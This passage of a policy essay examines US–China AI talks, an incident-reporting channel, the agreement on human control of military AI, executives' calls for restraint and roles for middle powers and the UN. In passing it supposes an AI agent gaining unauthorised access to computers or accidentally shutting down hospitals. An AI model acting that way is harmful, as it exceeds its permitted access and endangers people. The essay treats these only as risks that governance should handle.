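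UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of talks in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) relays the American account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

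| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Channel for incidents | Yes, to calm serious ones | Yes |
| Next round | By November | In November |

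The dispute over the name is harmless. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had adopted Trump's term and said the two sides could keep discussing it.

The agreement left more important matters open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would have to share.

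### When a rival would share bad news

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if either kind of incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

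Triolo also noted that neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. If companies were as slow to report as OpenAI was after the Medicare breach, a hotline between Washington and Beijing could go unused for weeks, even if both governments were willing to use it.

Even a government that knows about an incident may prefer to hide it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side has one incident a year that the other would want to hear about. A side loses 2 points, in embarrassment and lost secrets, when it sends a warning, and gains 10 when it receives one. If both are honest, each gains a net 8 points a year. If one side discovers that the other has hidden an incident, it stops sharing for good.

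Let *d* be the chance that the arrangement lasts another year, and *q* the chance that a hidden incident comes to light. The arrangement's expected value in all later years is 8*d* / (1 − *d*), so honesty pays if

*q* × 8*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2.

If every hidden incident comes to light, *d* has to be only 20%, much less than the 50% each side needed to hold back in the race. If one in ten comes to light, *d* has to be about 71%. The channel could therefore work between rivals who don't trust each other, provided each expects to catch the other hiding incidents and expects the relationship to continue. The channel is best suited to incidents that affect the other country's computers, because that country may well discover them anyway.

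### The November talks

On 10 November, Bessent gave more detail on US aims for the dialogue with China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests would be useful even if the two countries didn't trust each other, because a good test protects people wherever a developer uses it.

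It is unclear whether the promised round of talks took place. UDN gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of them. The officials may have met privately, or the talks may have been postponed.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi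 called more generally for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved, but would prevent few mistakes.

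The agreement requires little at present, because no leader wants a machine to start a war on his behalf. It would matter more if generals on one side began to fear that the other side's machines could decide faster and win. Each side would then want to keep humans in charge only if it was confident that the other was doing the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the agreement does not yet give either side that confidence.

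Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship could produce. He thinks China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

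He may be right, but the two governments went from an agreement in principle to a first round of talks in about four months.

A weakness of the dialogue is that it depends on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office. NATO's council and permanent staff let its work carry on when governments changed. An incident channel with its own technical staff, as Triolo suggests, would be a small step towards such an institution.

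### Companies that ask governments to lead

The most urgent calls for restraint have come from people who build the models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown, and Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman said he agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators.

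On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman called for international standards, secure channels for sharing news of incidents, and "accurate and speedy" reporting. His company had told Australia about the Medicare breach only thirteen days earlier. Yeni Şafak reports that he also said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that no person, company or country should use the strongest models to impose its views on everyone else. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the risks were "bigger than any one company".

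The prisoner's dilemma can explain this position. An executive whose company would lose by holding back alone can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals too.

Altman's argument was somewhat different. He denied that OpenAI was in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and said that the company had slowed on its own before and would again. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, which gave his claim some support. His view was closer than one might expect to that of Bengio, who told the same session that the race resulted from the companies' choices. But if a company can slow down alone without giving up too much, it needs a better reason to wait for governments. ABC News observed that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their calls to "pace the frontier".

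A company may also have self-interested reasons to ask for regulation. If an outside evaluation team costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. A rule that makes models safer can therefore also protect large companies from new competitors. A warning can also be good publicity. Amodei told the council that he thought Anthropic had the industry's best record of preventing the risks he was describing.

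The executives' warnings may still be true. Executives know things about unreleased models that governments don't, and a company that wanted only to sell its products would hardly call them a risk to humanity. Governments should check what the companies tell them, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside the companies and let the evaluators report their findings to someone other than the chief executive.

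Companies cannot do the rest of a leader's work. They can agree on standards, but newcomers can ignore those standards, and competition law may limit how far rivals can coordinate a slowdown. Companies also have no authority over the Chinese developers they fear. In the dispute over Mythos, Anthropic could invite foreign organisations only as far as the American government allowed.

### What smaller countries can offer

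In November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers called in a joint statement for international rules on military AI and a stronger role for the United Nations in making them. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, based on a South China Morning Post report, quotes John Gong, an economist in Beijing. He thinks Europe lacks the money, skilled people and energy to compete at the frontier, but still matters in governance and does not want to be left out.

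ASML's chipmaking machines give the Netherlands an unusual bargaining position. The Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his country's decision and opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on selling such equipment to China. Amodei's coalition would require members to deny this equipment to adversaries, so the Netherlands, the most important European candidate for membership, already disputes a central condition.

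The Dutch position also protects ASML's sales. A broker can have interests of its own as long as the parties think it will deal fairly with them. The Netherlands can talk to Beijing about military AI while relying on Washington for its defence, but it would have more influence if it worked with other countries. A small country that withholds equipment alone risks retaliation, whereas Washington would find it harder to punish several suppliers at once without damaging its own chip industry. The European-led coalition described earlier depends on countries bargaining together in this way, which they have not yet shown they are willing to do.

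Britain had a different advantage in the Mythos dispute because it could test models well, which gave the developer and Washington a reason to grant it early access. Other countries could earn access the same way by hiring skilled evaluators and sharing their results. This would cost far less than building a frontier model, and the tests would also protect people in countries that contributed nothing.

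### China and the United Nations

China presents itself as the champion of universal institutions. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to host in Shanghai. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. He also asked governments not to stretch the idea of national security, build technological barriers or provoke confrontation between blocs, according to El Balad's *الصين*.

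Each of those requests would help China, since American chip controls are a technological barrier that Washington justifies on national security grounds. That doesn't make the requests wrong. A poor country with weak cyberdefences has good reason to prefer an organisation that gives it a seat over a coalition that might invite it later. But a government gives up little by hosting meetings and would give up much more by opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors, which Wilkinson and colleagues think it could not accept.

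The UN can do little to compel the United States or China, because each can veto Security Council decisions. Its independent panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, can instead assess the evidence. The panel sells no models, so a warning from it should carry more weight than one from a company. If the panel could show roughly where the danger begins, it would also reduce the uncertainty that made Barrett's climate treaties collapse.

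ABC News reports that Trump continues to call fears about AI a "hoax", so the panel's findings may at first have more effect on other governments than on his administration, and may later have more effect on the next American one.

### Agreements ready for a crisis

If the United States and China won't accept strong limits now, other governments could prepare for a time when those two countries might. In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing agreements for use in a crisis. NATO's history gives the idea some support, because the allies already had a treaty to build on when the Korean War alarmed them.

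Middle powers could do much of the drafting, because it requires lawyers and engineers more than computing power. They could write terms for a temporary halt to large training runs and agree on who would inspect the data centres and what evidence would end the halt. Officials from the two great powers could comment on the drafts privately without committing their presidents to anything.

The plan would work best after an accident that frightened both governments but left them able to respond. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in China, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington might be reluctant to accept the blame. A prepared agreement would therefore need a procedure for establishing what had happened before either side was asked to stop anything. Some of the facts could come through the incident channel, which is another reason to settle its rules in advance.

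A crisis could also arrive too quickly or do too much damage for any agreement to help. Preparing an agreement still costs little compared with the losses it might prevent. Suppose a year of drafting costs $20 million and a disaster would cost $200 billion. The drafting would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that disaster by one in ten thousand.

### The leadership each has shown

| Candidate | Leadership in 2026 | Main limit |
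|---|---|---|
| United States | Some provision to allies; authority over who may use American models | Allies cannot rely on access, and safety rules for its companies are largely voluntary |
| United States and China together | Brokering with each other | No public rules for reporting incidents or checking promises |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Intellectual leadership; some provision of cyberdefence | They profit from the technology and cannot bind their rivals |
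| Netherlands and Britain | Brokering and testing, on a small scale | Neither can make a great power accept restraint |
| China | Sponsorship of universal talks, a form of brokering | It resists the inspections that strong rules would need |
| UN panel on AI | Intellectual leadership | It depends on governments to act on its findings |

The fifth premise is therefore partly true. Several candidates are willing to lead where leading requires little sacrifice or serves their interests fairly soon. That may be enough for shared tests, incident reports and access to defensive tools. No candidate has authority over both the United States and China, and neither government has offered to accept such an authority.

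A far-sighted government could take a less ambitious step, without giving up any sovereignty, by paying for the guards at a data centre in another country. In the example of the five sites, the other parties would have gained by paying to secure the weakest one. No government appears to have publicly offered to pay for such guards.
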